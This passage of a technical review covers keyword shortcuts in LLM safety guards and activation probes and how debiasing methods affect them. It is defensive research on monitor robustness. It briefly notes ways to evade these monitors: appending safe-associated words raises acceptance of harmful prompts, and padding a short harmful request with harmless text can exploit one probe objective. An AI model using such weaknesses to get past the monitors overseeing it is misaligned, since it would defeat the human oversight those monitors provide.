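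### Keyword tests on safety guards

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, tested keyword reliance directly on modern guards. They ranked the words in the guards' training data by local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log[p(y | w) / p(y)]

The logarithm measures how much more likely label y becomes when word w is present, and p(w, y) gives more weight to common combinations. In the toy data, a harm word that appears in 450 harmful and 50 harmless requests scores 0.45 × ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.26. A slang term that appears in 10 requests, all harmful, scores only 0.01 × ln 2 = 0.007. The measure therefore tends to find common words and miss rare ones. For WildGuard, the strongest signs of a safe prompt were "?", "I", "What", "How" and "can". These mostly reflect that safe prompts in its training data are often questions.

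Tasawong and colleagues then drew between 1 and 100 words at random from the 100 most associated with harm and combined them into meaningless prompts, such as "controversial target from against:". WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, generally rejected prompts more often when they contained more of these words, but this pattern did not hold for prompts made of random words. Feng and colleagues reasonably object that adding many such words may change a prompt's meaning or add real evidence of harm.

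The reverse test avoids some of this problem because the harmful request stays intact. Tasawong and colleagues appended words associated with safe prompts to 683 harmful prompts from OR-Bench. NemoGuard eventually accepted 135 of them, up from about 40, and WildGuard accepted 20, up from about 5, so the words affected NemoGuard much more. The original counts are estimates based on each model's recall on the unmodified prompts.

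However, WildGuard relies on more than keywords. By these word lists, XSTest's harmful prompts look safer than the safe prompts in WildGuard's training data. In the harmful XSTest prompts, 36% of words are associated with safety and 14% with harm, compared with 33% and 17% in the safe training prompts. WildGuard still flagged 91.5% of the harmful XSTest prompts, and 98.4% of the XSTest prompts it flagged were harmful.

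To reduce the guard's reliance on keywords without retraining, Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words in each prompt, scored the shuffled version, and subtracted part of that score:

adjusted score = f(X) − α · λ · f(shuffled X)

Here f gives the guard's logits, α sets the strength of the correction, and λ depends on the share of keywords in the prompt. The table shows WildGuard's averages over six benchmarks when the correction targets words associated with harm. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

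| α | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.6% | 69.2% | 79.6% |
| 0.2 | 93.0% | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| 0.4 | 92.2% | 71.5% | 80.5% |
| 0.6 | 90.9% | 72.7% | 80.8% |
| 0.8 | 89.1% | 73.9% | 80.8% |
| 1.0 | 86.3% | 75.0% | 80.2% |

With subtraction at full strength, for every 100 harmful prompts, the guard would raise roughly 29 false alarms instead of 42 but miss 14 prompts instead of 6. Raising the threshold would also trade recall for precision, and the table doesn't show whether subtraction gives a better tradeoff. Correcting for words associated with safety had the opposite effect, raising recall to 95.0% and lowering precision to 65.1%.

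Subtraction at test time and product-of-experts training can give the same answer in a simple case. If the toy classifier's score for a shuffled request is 2.20 × cue, subtracting it in full leaves 1.39 × meaning. But subtraction can only use what the guard has already learned. If the guard never learned to use meaning because keywords solved its training data, removing the keyword score leaves nothing useful. Product-of-experts training changes which examples affect learning most, which pushes the guard to learn meaning. It also adds no computation at test time, whereas subtraction requires scoring every prompt twice. Tasawong and colleagues themselves conclude that developers should address shortcuts during training.

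How well subtraction works also depends on the scale of the scores. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) subtracted each model's average bias towards an identity from its predicted score. This greatly improved recall for two older hate-speech detectors but had little effect on Llama Guard 3, whose scores lie mostly near 0 or 1. Working with logits, as Tasawong and colleagues did, avoids part of this problem.

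### An n-gram model for guards and probes

A developer could use an n-gram classifier as the bias-only model for a safety monitor, but no published test of this seems to exist. The closest work is on other tasks. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) used a product of experts to separate a preference for long answers from human intent in a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) used a deliberately biased linear classifier to debias other linear classifiers on frozen image features.

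The n-gram classifier could be a logistic regression on word counts, like the baseline that Tsatsos compared with probes, which gives less weight to words that occur in most prompts. For a guard, the developer would add the classifier's log-odds to z(unsafe) − z(safe) during fine-tuning. For a probe, they would enter the formula as a fixed offset:

p̂ = σ(w · a + b + c(x))

Here a is the activation vector, c(x) is the n-gram classifier's log-odds, and training adjusts only w and b. The deployed probe uses w · a + b, with a new threshold set on ordinary traffic. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) notes that a separate bias-only model increases the compute needed for training, but an n-gram classifier needs very little compared with a language model.

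The main danger is that the n-gram classifier will be too accurate. Word counts alone were nearly enough to classify the examples in the datasets that Wang and colleagues used for probes, and in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) a word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.90–0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak detection. Suppose the n-gram classifier is 98% confident in each prediction and is right on 980 of 1,000 examples. At the start of training, the 20 it gets wrong will together influence the main model as much as the other 980 combined. If 2% of the labels are wrong, many of those 20 may be labelling errors.

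The bias-only model should therefore be deliberately weak. *DBR* (2025), for example, uses a small network that sees only the top shortcut words in each text and trains for one pass on 1,000 to 3,000 examples. For a monitor, the features might be a list of harm words, final punctuation and whether the request is a question or a command. Leaving out most nouns and verbs would reduce the risk of removing meaning along with the shortcuts, though harm words such as "bomb" also carry some meaning.

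The developer should also score each training example with a bias-only model that wasn't trained on it, for instance by splitting the data into five parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the other four. Otherwise, overfitting will make the bias-only model overconfident, and the main model will learn to count harm words as signs of safety. Logistic regression is less prone to this overconfidence than naive Bayes, which treats overlapping n-grams as independent evidence.

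A probe also needs regularization or early stopping. Without either, if the probe can separate the training data perfectly, the offset c(x) ends up having no effect on its direction, just as example weights don't.

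## Can keyword reliance be reduced without naming the keywords?

Developers can reduce keyword reliance without a list of keywords, but only if the shortcut differs from the real signal in a way the method can exploit. For example, the model may learn the shortcut first, or the shortcut may appear in only a few words or account for much of the variation in the activations. The best evidence on safety probes comes from conversations about biology, where a new training objective greatly improved detection at strict thresholds.

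### Training twice

The simplest method uses a model's own mistakes to find the examples where the shortcut fails. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train an ordinary model for a limited number of steps and collect the set E of training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model that counts each of those examples λ times:

minimise over f: λ · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over E + Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over all other examples

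The first round has to stop early, because a large network would eventually fit the exceptions too and leave E empty.

In the toy data, the best pooled classifier is wrong on exactly the 100 requests where the harm word misleads. With λ = 9, those 100 requests together count as much as the other 900, and the second model gives the harm word no weight. With λ = 50, the harm word's weight falls to −1.71, so the second model treats it as evidence that a request is harmless.

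On CivilComments, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 57.4% to 69.3% without group labels for the training examples. Group DRO, which uses those labels, does about as well on this dataset, and so does balancing toxic and non-toxic comments. On MultiNLI, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 72.6%, about 5 points short of group DRO, and average accuracy fell by almost 4 points.

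The error set for CivilComments contained 97% of the worst group's examples, which made up 7.8% of the set compared with 0.9% of the training data. On Waterbirds, swapping each error for a random example from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by less than one percentage point. The method therefore seems to work by changing the mix of groups, and the particular examples matter little.

The developer still has to know the cue to choose λ and the length of the first round. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, below the 47.2% that ordinary training reached on CelebA. But a small labelled validation set can be enough, since 119 images worked as well as the full set on Waterbirds.

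### When errors mark bad labels instead

Suppose annotators mislabel 2% of the toy requests at random. A first model that follows the cue then disagrees with the labels on about 116 requests, of which 98 are real exceptions to the cue and 18 are mislabeled. If the cue agreed with the true label 99% of the time, there would be about 10 real exceptions and 20 wrong labels. If the first model classified every request correctly by its meaning, all 20 of its apparent errors would be wrong labels, and counting those requests 50 times each would give them more weight than the 980 correctly labeled ones.

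In *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022) tried to separate the two kinds of error. They measured how far each example's internal representation was from the average for its labelled class, relative to that class's spread. They did not upweight errors that were unusually far away. In samples of 100 from FEVER, they found 24 annotation errors among the outliers and 1 among the other examples. On MultiNLI, the figures were 10 and 4.

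This raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 75.5% to 77.3% but did not change it on FEVER. Most of the sampled outliers had correct labels, so the filter also drops examples that are merely unusual. For a monitor, those could include harmful requests in rare slang, and it particularly needs to learn from such requests.

The method has the opposite problem when the first model makes almost no errors. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) trained a small Llama model to classify sentiment in data where capitalisation indicated the label in 99% of examples. The first model misclassified only 7 of 10,000 training examples. On text without the cue, Just Train Twice did slightly worse than ordinary training. Activation probes could have this problem too, since they often separate their training data perfectly.

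### Finding what the errors share

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang) uses errors on held-out data to find the shortcut in a model's representations. It takes examples from different classes that the model puts in the same class, such as a harmless question about bombs and a request to build one when a monitor flags both. It then learns a few directions such that the part of each representation along them is enough to produce the shared prediction. Finally, it retrains the last layer to classify the full representations correctly but do badly when given only that part.

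The method needs no group labels, even for choosing settings, because Zheng and colleagues chose them by accuracy on the worst class. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.9% on CivilComments, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training and 68.3% for Just Train Twice.

Most of that gain may come from retraining the last layer on held-out comments with balanced classes, which reached 76.6% without any search for shortcuts. On chest X-rays, the method also helped when the "shortcut" directions were random. Since the method changes only the last layer, a developer could apply it to an activation probe.

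### Requiring more than one suspicious passage

Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on 16-token windows and weighted each window's loss by the exponential of its score, so the highest-scoring windows dominated the total loss. If one window scores 6 and 200 others score 0, that one window gets two-thirds of the weight. Maximum pooling gives it all the weight. With either method, the probe can learn to recognise a harmful conversation from a single technical term, and then flag a biologist who uses the same term.

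He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, changed the training objective in two ways. First, they average the K highest window scores, with K = 8 in most experiments:

S = (1/K) Σ z̄ₜ, summing over the K highest-scoring windows

Here z̄ₜ is the average token score in the window ending at token t. Training applies the usual cross-entropy loss to σ(S). Second, they penalise uneven scores:

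V = Σ pₜ(z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ, where pₜ = σ(z̄ₜ/2) and μ = Σ pₜz̄ₜ / Σ pₜ

total loss = cross-entropy(y, σ(S)) + 0.01 · (1 − y) · V

The weights pₜ make suspicious windows count more. The factor 1 − y switches the penalty off for harmful conversations, which may contain several separate harmful passages among harmless ones. Applying the penalty to harmful conversations too made results worse.

The penalty still affects training after the probe has classified a harmless conversation correctly. Suppose 84 windows score −10 and the 16 that contain a technical term score −3. The cross-entropy loss is only 0.049, but the penalty adds 0.066, so training still moves the scores of those 16 windows towards the rest.

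Averaging the top eight windows doesn't strictly require separate pieces of evidence. A new window starts at every token, so one high-scoring token falls in 16 windows and can raise all of the top eight by itself. The deployed probe uses a running average of scores instead of this one, as the earlier probe did. The benefit may therefore come more from how the new objective distributes learning during training than from a need for separate evidence.

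The table shows results on biological misuse as log-space AUROC, which covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives more weight to the lower rates.

| Training objective | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' objective | 65.4% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| Same, with the penalty | 69.0% | 63.2% | 72.8% |
| Top eight windows | 78.8% | 77.7% | 82.9% |
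| Top eight windows, with the penalty | 82.2% | 80.5% | 84.6% |

He and colleagues also report a 35.55% gain in recall at 1% FPR. This is probably in percentage points, because the 16.80% gain in log-space AUROC reported alongside it is the difference between 82.15% and 65.35% for Llama.

The biology results average two tests. One compares attacks with ordinary WildChat conversations, and the other compares harmful and harmless conversations that are all about biology. Working back from the averages gives gains for the new objective of about 32 points with Qwen and 27 with Gemma on the all-biology test, but only 7 and 1 on the WildChat test. We would expect this difference if the earlier probe relied on biological vocabulary.

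Gains were smaller elsewhere. For chemical weapons, the team trained on synthetic requests and tested on 895 red-team attacks and about 3,100 harmless texts, mostly science questions and chemistry chats. Log-space AUROC rose by 2 to 3 points. On McKenzie and colleagues' general high-stakes data, it rose by 0.3 to 1.1 points, and a fine-tuned text classifier scored 74.0%, against 66.5% for the probe on Llama. He and colleagues suggest that the categories in this data are loosely defined and that the conversations, at about 300 tokens rather than 3,000, are too short to show sustained intent.

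### Would more harmless data have done the same?

He and colleagues argue that the false alarms were not due only to a lack of harmless examples. Cunningham and colleagues had already trained on a substantial amount of harmless text from the relevant fields, yet false alarms persisted. That data was not enough for their objective, but He and colleagues did not vary the harmless data, so better-matched data might still be enough. Karne's experiments with text guards suggest that the style and subject of the harmless data can matter a great deal.

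The most direct test of keyword reliance used 448 harmless prompts built around 64 alarming biological terms, in settings such as crossword clues and typo corrections. Every probe and the fine-tuned classifier did worse on these prompts than on the main biology tests. The new objective beat the old one by only 1.5 AUROC points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen.

Long expert conversations are still hard to classify because technical terms recur throughout, so the suspicious scores are not isolated. The new probe also flagged players asking for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. An attacker could exploit the objective by surrounding a short harmful request with harmless text.

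### Whitening and the preference for large features

Whitening removes a linear probe's preference for high-variance directions. The preference comes from the maximum-margin solution, which a weakly regularized probe approaches on separable data:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i

Here yᵢ is +1 or −1 and the data have an average of zero. Holstege and colleagues rewrite the quantity being minimised using the directions along which the activations vary independently of one another:

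‖w‖² = Σₖ vₖ²/dₖ

The variance along direction k is dₖ, and vₖ is the weight the probe would need if that variance were 1. Dividing by dₖ makes the penalty smaller for weight on high-variance directions.

Suppose a cue takes values of ±5 and meaning takes values of ±1. A score of ±1 then requires a weight of 0.2 on the cue, which adds 0.04 to ‖w‖², or a weight of 1 on meaning, which adds 1. The probe will therefore rely on the cue if it can fit the exceptions, where the cue gives the wrong label, some other way. With thousands of features, it can usually memorise those examples from their random peculiarities. Whitening rescales every direction to a variance of 1, so the same score adds the same amount to ‖w‖² whichever of the two features produces it.

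Whitening removes only the advantage a cue gets from its size. In the toy data, neither feature separates the classes, and the harm word gets more weight because it predicts the label better. An unregularized probe would make the same predictions on this data with or without whitening.

Whitening raised a linear probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and also helped significantly on CelebA. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, the only text dataset of the three. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not lie along high-variance directions, or that the model may need them for the task. Both could also be true of harm words, so the image results give little reason to expect whitening to help a monitor.

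Whitening can also amplify noise. If a direction has a variance of 0.0001, whitening multiplies its values by 100, whether or not they carry information. Such small variances are common when there are about as many features as examples, as with 4,000 activations and 4,000 requests. Holstege and colleagues therefore used a shrinkage estimator, which corrects the estimated variances before rescaling.

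### Choosing which components a probe can use

A developer can also restrict a probe to a few directions in the model's activations. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained deception probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on three other datasets. They first found the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most (the top principal components), then looked for subsets of these on which a probe would transfer.

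The best subsets contained 8 to 15 components on average. Yoo and Skapars found them by adding whichever component most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the target dataset. They fitted the probe's weights on role-playing data only and scored the probe on target examples held out from the search. The result shows that a useful subset exists, but a developer couldn't use this search to find one for attacks nobody has labelled.

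The second method used no target data. For each component, a language model read the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring training examples, described how the two groups differed, and rated how well that difference should carry over to new settings. The probe used the 19 components that received the top rating in both of two runs.

| Components used | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
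| No selection (all activations) | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The language model's choices closed 78% of the gap on the first dataset and 25% on the second. On the third, where the original probe already scored 0.874, the method made little difference. Choosing the components with the most variance did much worse than choosing with target labels on both datasets in the table. Variance alone was therefore a poor guide to which components would transfer, although whitening relies on it.

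### Asking the watched model to classify

Another approach adds an instruction to the input to change what the watched model computes before the probe reads it. Tillman and Mossing showed in 2025 that adding a task description helped probes on GPT-4o. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) varied the wording of the removable suffix that David and colleagues had used against typos, to find out which part of the instruction matters. The full version was an instruction to begin the reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. A content-free version used the labels A and B instead.

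They tested each probe on datasets it was not trained on. The table gives average recall at 1% FPR over nine sets of harmful inputs, calculated from the paper's results for each dataset.

| Added instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 30% | 18% |
| Classify as A or B | 22% | 34% | 35% |
| Classify as malicious or benign | 51% | 35% | 42% |

On Llama and Gemma, the two classification instructions improved AUROC about equally, by 3 to 4 points, but naming the criterion gave higher recall at the strict threshold. On Qwen, naming the criterion added almost nothing. For Gemma, an instruction just to read the message carefully raised recall by 17 points, so part of the gain comes from adding any text. David and Fomin treat the recall figures as evidence of the effect's direction rather than its exact size, because recall at one strict threshold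 varies a lot.

Here the developer has to define harm but doesn't have to identify the misleading words. It is unclear whether the probe then relies less on those words, because the study includes no matched pairs or harmless requests chosen for their alarming vocabulary. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects true harmfulness.

### The angle between label and shortcut

Singh's study takes a different approach and does require the cue to be named. It fits one linear probe for the label and another for the cue, then measures how closely their directions align:

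entanglement = |w_label · w_cue| / (‖w_label‖ ‖w_cue‖)

A value of 0 means the directions are at right angles, and 1 means they lie along the same line. During fine-tuning, a penalty discourages the model from representing the label and the cue along correlated directions. Singh tested the penalty on two models with about a billion parameters each, using training data in which the cue matched the label in 99% of examples.

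| Cue | Model | Accuracy without the shortcut, ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | Llama 3.2 1B | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Capitalisation | Gemma 3 1B | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Word overlap | Llama 3.2 1B | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Word overlap | Gemma 3 1B | 81.3% | 91.3% |
| Speaker prefix | Llama 3.2 1B | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma 3 1B | 88.2% | 88.0% |

The improvement is exactly 10.0 points in all four successful cases. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so other researchers should replicate the result before anyone relies on it.

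Low entanglement between a cue's direction and the label's doesn't rule out reliance on the cue. In the speaker-prefix test, the entanglement was only 0.007, but Llama's accuracy still fell by 14 points when the prefix no longer gave away the answer. Singh interprets the result as showing that a cue does little harm when its direction is nearly at right angles to the label's.

For an activation probe, a developer could apply such a penalty only to the probe's own direction, much as the projection methods do.

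### What each method assumes

| Method | How the shortcut should differ from the real signal | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | The model learns it first | Cue labels for validation data |
| ShortcutProbe | It leads to the same prediction for different classes | Held-out examples with class labels |
| Segment coherence | It is brief | Conversations with harm labels |
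| Whitening | It has high variance | Nothing extra |
| Component selection | A reader can recognise it as superficial | A language model's ratings, or target labels |
| Prompted probes | The model separates it from harm when asked to classify | A description of harm |
| Entanglement penalty | Its direction overlaps with the label's | Cue labels for probe training |

A harm word that appears once in a long conversation is a brief cue, and a model is likely to learn it early. The same word repeated throughout a technical discussion is a sustained cue, though a model may still learn it first. Directness is always a sustained cue, so penalising isolated spikes would do little to reduce a model's reliance on it.

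The "learned first" assumption may hold better for text monitors than for activation probes, because the model a probe reads may already represent both harm words and intent.

Variance is the easiest of these properties to check. A developer can compute the average difference in activations between requests with and without a few suspected keywords, then measure how much the training activations vary along that direction. But this requires a rough list of keywords, which the developer could also use to balance the training data.

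## When is a shortcut removed, and when is it only hidden?

Most debiasing methods change a model's verdicts without removing the lexical cue from its internal representation. When researchers retrained debiased models on biased data, the shortcut returned almost completely in some experiments and only partly in others. But a monitor can work well while its representation still contains the cue, and it may need the cue to do so.

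### Four meanings of "removed"

Researchers who report removing a shortcut may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Stable verdicts | Changing the cue, and nothing else, doesn't change the verdict |
| Linear erasure | A linear classifier can't recover the cue from the representation |
| Full erasure | No practical classifier can recover the cue, including a neural network |
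| Non-use | The monitor doesn't use the cue at any step in computing its verdict |

A probe's verdicts can stay the same when a cue changes, even if the cue hasn't been linearly erased from the activations. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one equal to the cue (+1 or −1) and the other representing meaning. The verdict of a probe with weights (0, 1) depends only on meaning, but a new probe with weights (1, 0) recovers the cue perfectly.

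Linear erasure does not imply full erasure. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, each +1 or −1 at random, and the cue is their product. Each coordinate averages zero whether the cue is +1 or −1, so a linear classifier learns nothing, but a small neural network can compute the product and recover the cue every time.

A monitor's verdicts can also be stable because it uses the cue. Suppose the coordinates are (meaning + cue, cue) and the monitor subtracts the second from the first. The result is meaning alone, so harm words don't affect the verdict. But deleting the second coordinate changes the score to meaning + cue, and harm words then raise it.

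Linear erasure doesn't guarantee stable verdicts either. In the toy data, erasing the cue without first balancing the groups left the score equal to meaning − 0.48 × cue, so adding a harm word lowers the score by 0.96.

The result of a recovery test depends on the data used to fit the classifier. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) fits separate classifiers within each task class, and reports that a concept can be hard to recover overall but easier to recover within a class. Similarly, logistic regression on all the requests does not recover the cue from the toy score above, but a linear classifier fitted only to harmful requests, with equal weight given to those with and without harm words, identifies the cue 90% of the time.

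A test on unbalanced data can also suggest that a representation contains a cue when it doesn't. In the toy data, a representation that contains only meaning still predicts with 74% accuracy whether a request has a harm word, because harmful-looking requests contain harm words more often.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed how accurately a classifier can detect something by using features correlated with it. They trained probes to recognise 148 kinds of object from an image network's activations. For each object, they then trained a second probe whose "positive" examples were all images without the object that the first probe had wrongly flagged. These second probes still recognised the object with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. Similarly, a new classifier that seems to recover harm words may be detecting the topic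 instead.

### Debiased models that encode the cue more clearly

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested whether models that rely less on a cue also encode it less. They fine-tuned BERT in the ordinary way and with three debiasing methods (product of experts, debiased focal loss and confidence regularisation). They froze each model and trained a linear probe to predict from its representation of a sentence pair whether the pair contained the cue. Half of the probe's examples contained the cue.

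One cue was word overlap, where every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. A stricter cue was that the second sentence is a subsequence of the first. For negation, the researchers checked whether the second sentence contained any of 27 negative words.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how easily a probe finds the cue, so they measured description length. This is the number of bits needed to send the cue labels to someone who already has the representations. The probe trains on 2% of the examples and predicts the labels of the next batch, then trains on both and predicts the batch after that. Confident, correct predictions save bits. Guessing costs one bit per example, so

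compression = number of examples / bits used

A compression of 1 means the representation does not help. For word overlap on MultiNLI, with 18,542 training examples, a compression of 3.2 corresponds to about 5,800 bits, and a compression of 4.8 to about 3,900 bits.

The table gives the overlap results. The last column covers only HANS pairs in which overlap suggests the wrong answer. TinyBERT is a bias-only model with 4.4 million parameters, chosen because such a small network tends to learn shortcuts.

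| Training method | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on misleading HANS pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 91.7% | 65.3% |
| Focal loss, overlap features | 4.0 | 92.6% | 67.4% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
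| Focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Every debiased model did better on the misleading pairs than the ordinary model did, but the cue was also easier to extract from it. Strengthening the debiasing by raising focal loss's γ from 1 to 4 also made the cue easier to extract.

Mendelson and Belinkov then calculated how closely extractability tracked improvement on the hard test sets.

| Cue | SNLI | MultiNLI | FEVER |
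|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.75 | 0.36 | – |
| Subsequence | 0.67 | 0.63 | – |
| Negation words | 0.76 | −0.26 | 0.29 |

Six of the seven correlations are positive, but each is based on only six to eight models, and none is individually significant at the 5% level. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is stronger evidence, though it has exceptions. On SNLI, confidence regularisation lowered compression for overlap from 4.6 to 4.2 but raised accuracy on the misleading HANS pairs from 48% to 62%. One focal-loss model showed the same pattern. For negation on MultiNLI, every debiased model encoded the cue more clearly, but some did no better on the hard test set.

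### Two readings of the result

Debiasing may have taught only the final layer to ignore the cue, in which case the cue could regain its influence as soon as that layer changes. Alternatively, the model may represent the cue in order to discount it, as in the subtraction example. Product of experts and focal loss put most weight on examples where the cue fails, and a model can treat those examples differently if it can recognise them.

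Some of the evidence fits the second reading. The debiased models were not much better than the ordinary one at encoding nine other linguistic properties, such as tense and sentence length, so the training seems to have affected how they encode the cue in particular. Mendelson and Belinkov say that greater extractability is "not necessarily a bad trait". But the SNLI exceptions show that a model can improve without encoding the cue more clearly.

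A model might also have reversed the shortcut, treating overlap as evidence that the second sentence does *not* follow. It would then do well on the misleading HANS pairs. In the toy data, focal loss gives the cue a weight of (1 − γ) × 2.20, which is −6.59 when γ is 4. Reversal could therefore help explain why the cue became easier to extract as γ rose. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because another focal-loss model had a compression of 4.9 with γ = 1, the value that gives the cue zero weight in the toy data.

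Extractability can't settle which reading is right, but retraining part of the model gives more direct evidence.

### Experiments in which the shortcut returned

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies. They debiased the training data either by balancing men and women within each occupation or by deleting names and gendered words. They then retrained only the model's last layer on the original, biased data.

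The gender gap in the table is the correlation, across occupations, between the share of women and how much better the model recognises women than men. The compression values are for gender and were measured before the last layer was retrained.

| First-stage training data | Compression | Gender gap, before retraining | Gender gap, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
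| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by discarding examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words deleted | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Discarding examples reduced the gap most, but retraining one layer undid about 80% of the improvement. Deleting gendered words removed much more gender information from the representation, and retraining barely changed the gap. But that method had reduced the gap only slightly, so retraining had little improvement to undo.

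A second task gave a better result. Models had to work out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because she was busy". The researchers added copies of the training examples with male terms changed to female ones. The gap in F1 between sentences that match stereotypes and those that don't fell from 6.6 to 2.3 points. When the researchers retrained the final layers on the original data, the gap rose only to 3.7, compared with 6.1 for a model trained on the original data throughout. Compression had also fallen, from 1.98 to 1.50, so the data change seems to have altered the representation as well as the model's answers.

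Retraining on biased data is a demanding test because it rewards the model for using the shortcut again. It measures how easily a shortcut can return, but doesn't show that one will return without such retraining.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, retrained the whole network instead of one layer. Their hate-speech classifiers overreacted to words for social groups, such as "muslim". To prevent this, they penalised the model when deleting such a word changed its output:

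loss = classification loss + α Σ φ(w, x)²

Here φ(w, x) is the change in the prediction for text x when word w is deleted, and α sets the penalty's strength. A model was debiased on half of a dataset and then fine-tuned on the other half without the penalty. The table shows the gap between the overall false-positive rate and the rates for sentences that mention particular groups, so lower is better.

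| Training | Template sentences | Real posts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.5 | 35.6 |
| With the penalty | 4.8 | 18.7 |
| Ordinary, then ordinary | 17.7 | 37.4 |
| With the penalty, then ordinary | 10.0 | 34.3 |

On template sentences, some of the benefit remained. The gap was 43% smaller than after two rounds of ordinary training, but twice as large as when the penalty was applied directly. On real posts, nearly all the benefit disappeared. The template figures are probably more reliable, because that test has far more examples.

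Freezing the encoder in the second stage didn't reliably preserve the benefit. When Jin and colleagues transferred models between two hate-speech datasets, freezing reduced the template gap from 12.2 to 7.8 in one direction but increased it from 6.9 to 8.2 in the other. They suggest that a classifier on top of a frozen encoder has less capacity and may rely on simple, spurious features.

### Why deleting one direction proves little

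A cue that has been removed under one definition can still be easy to detect under another. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested two methods for removing gender from word embeddings. In both, a word's bias was its position along the direction from "she" to "he". One method deleted that component from words that should be neutral, and the other trained new embeddings that kept gender information in a single coordinate.

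Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender bias in the original embeddings and clustered their debiased vectors into two groups. The groups matched the words' original gender associations with 92.5% accuracy for the first debiasing method and 85.6% for the second. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the associations of 4,000 others with 88.9% and 96.5% accuracy, respectively.

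The debiasing had barely changed the distances between most words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Similarly, "bomb" might still be close to "detonator" after the main harm-word direction is deleted.

The clustering also shows that the first two claims in the table at the start of this section need tests other than the one these methods optimised. The algorithm separates two clusters with a flat boundary, so a linear classifier could have recovered gender at least as well on those 1,000 words. *How Far Can It Go?* (2023) similarly finds that each technique it tested hid gender bias from some measures but not all, and that none consistently changed bias in downstream tasks when used alone.

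Deleting a direction inside a working model raises the same problem. Jiang gives an example in which an activation holds two copies of the same value, (y, y), and a probe reads the first. After someone deletes the first copy, the original probe fails, but a new one can read the second. If the model also reads the second copy, its output won't change, even though that output depends on y.

Jiang tested this in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. In 58 of 60 runs, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of its original accuracy after one direction was deleted. On two of the three tasks, deleting that direction reduced the network's accuracy by at most 4.9%. The networks still seemed to need the information, because deleting directions repeatedly, until new probes failed or 100 directions were gone, removed 78–98% of above-chance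 accuracy in nine of ten cases. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4%.

The one clear exception was a run in which deleting 23 directions reduced a new probe to chance but didn't affect the network's accuracy. The network may have stored the information nonlinearly. Complete deletion is also harder in larger models. In fine-tuned models with 130 to 160 million parameters, only 4 of 16 attempts reduced the probe to chance by deleting at most 256 directions.

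Protecting against nonlinear classifiers also removes useful information. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, introduce a method that erases nonlinear traces step by step and measures how much is lost as the erasure proceeds. The loss was smaller on representations from more capable models, which separate different attributes better.

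### When a hidden cue matters for a monitor

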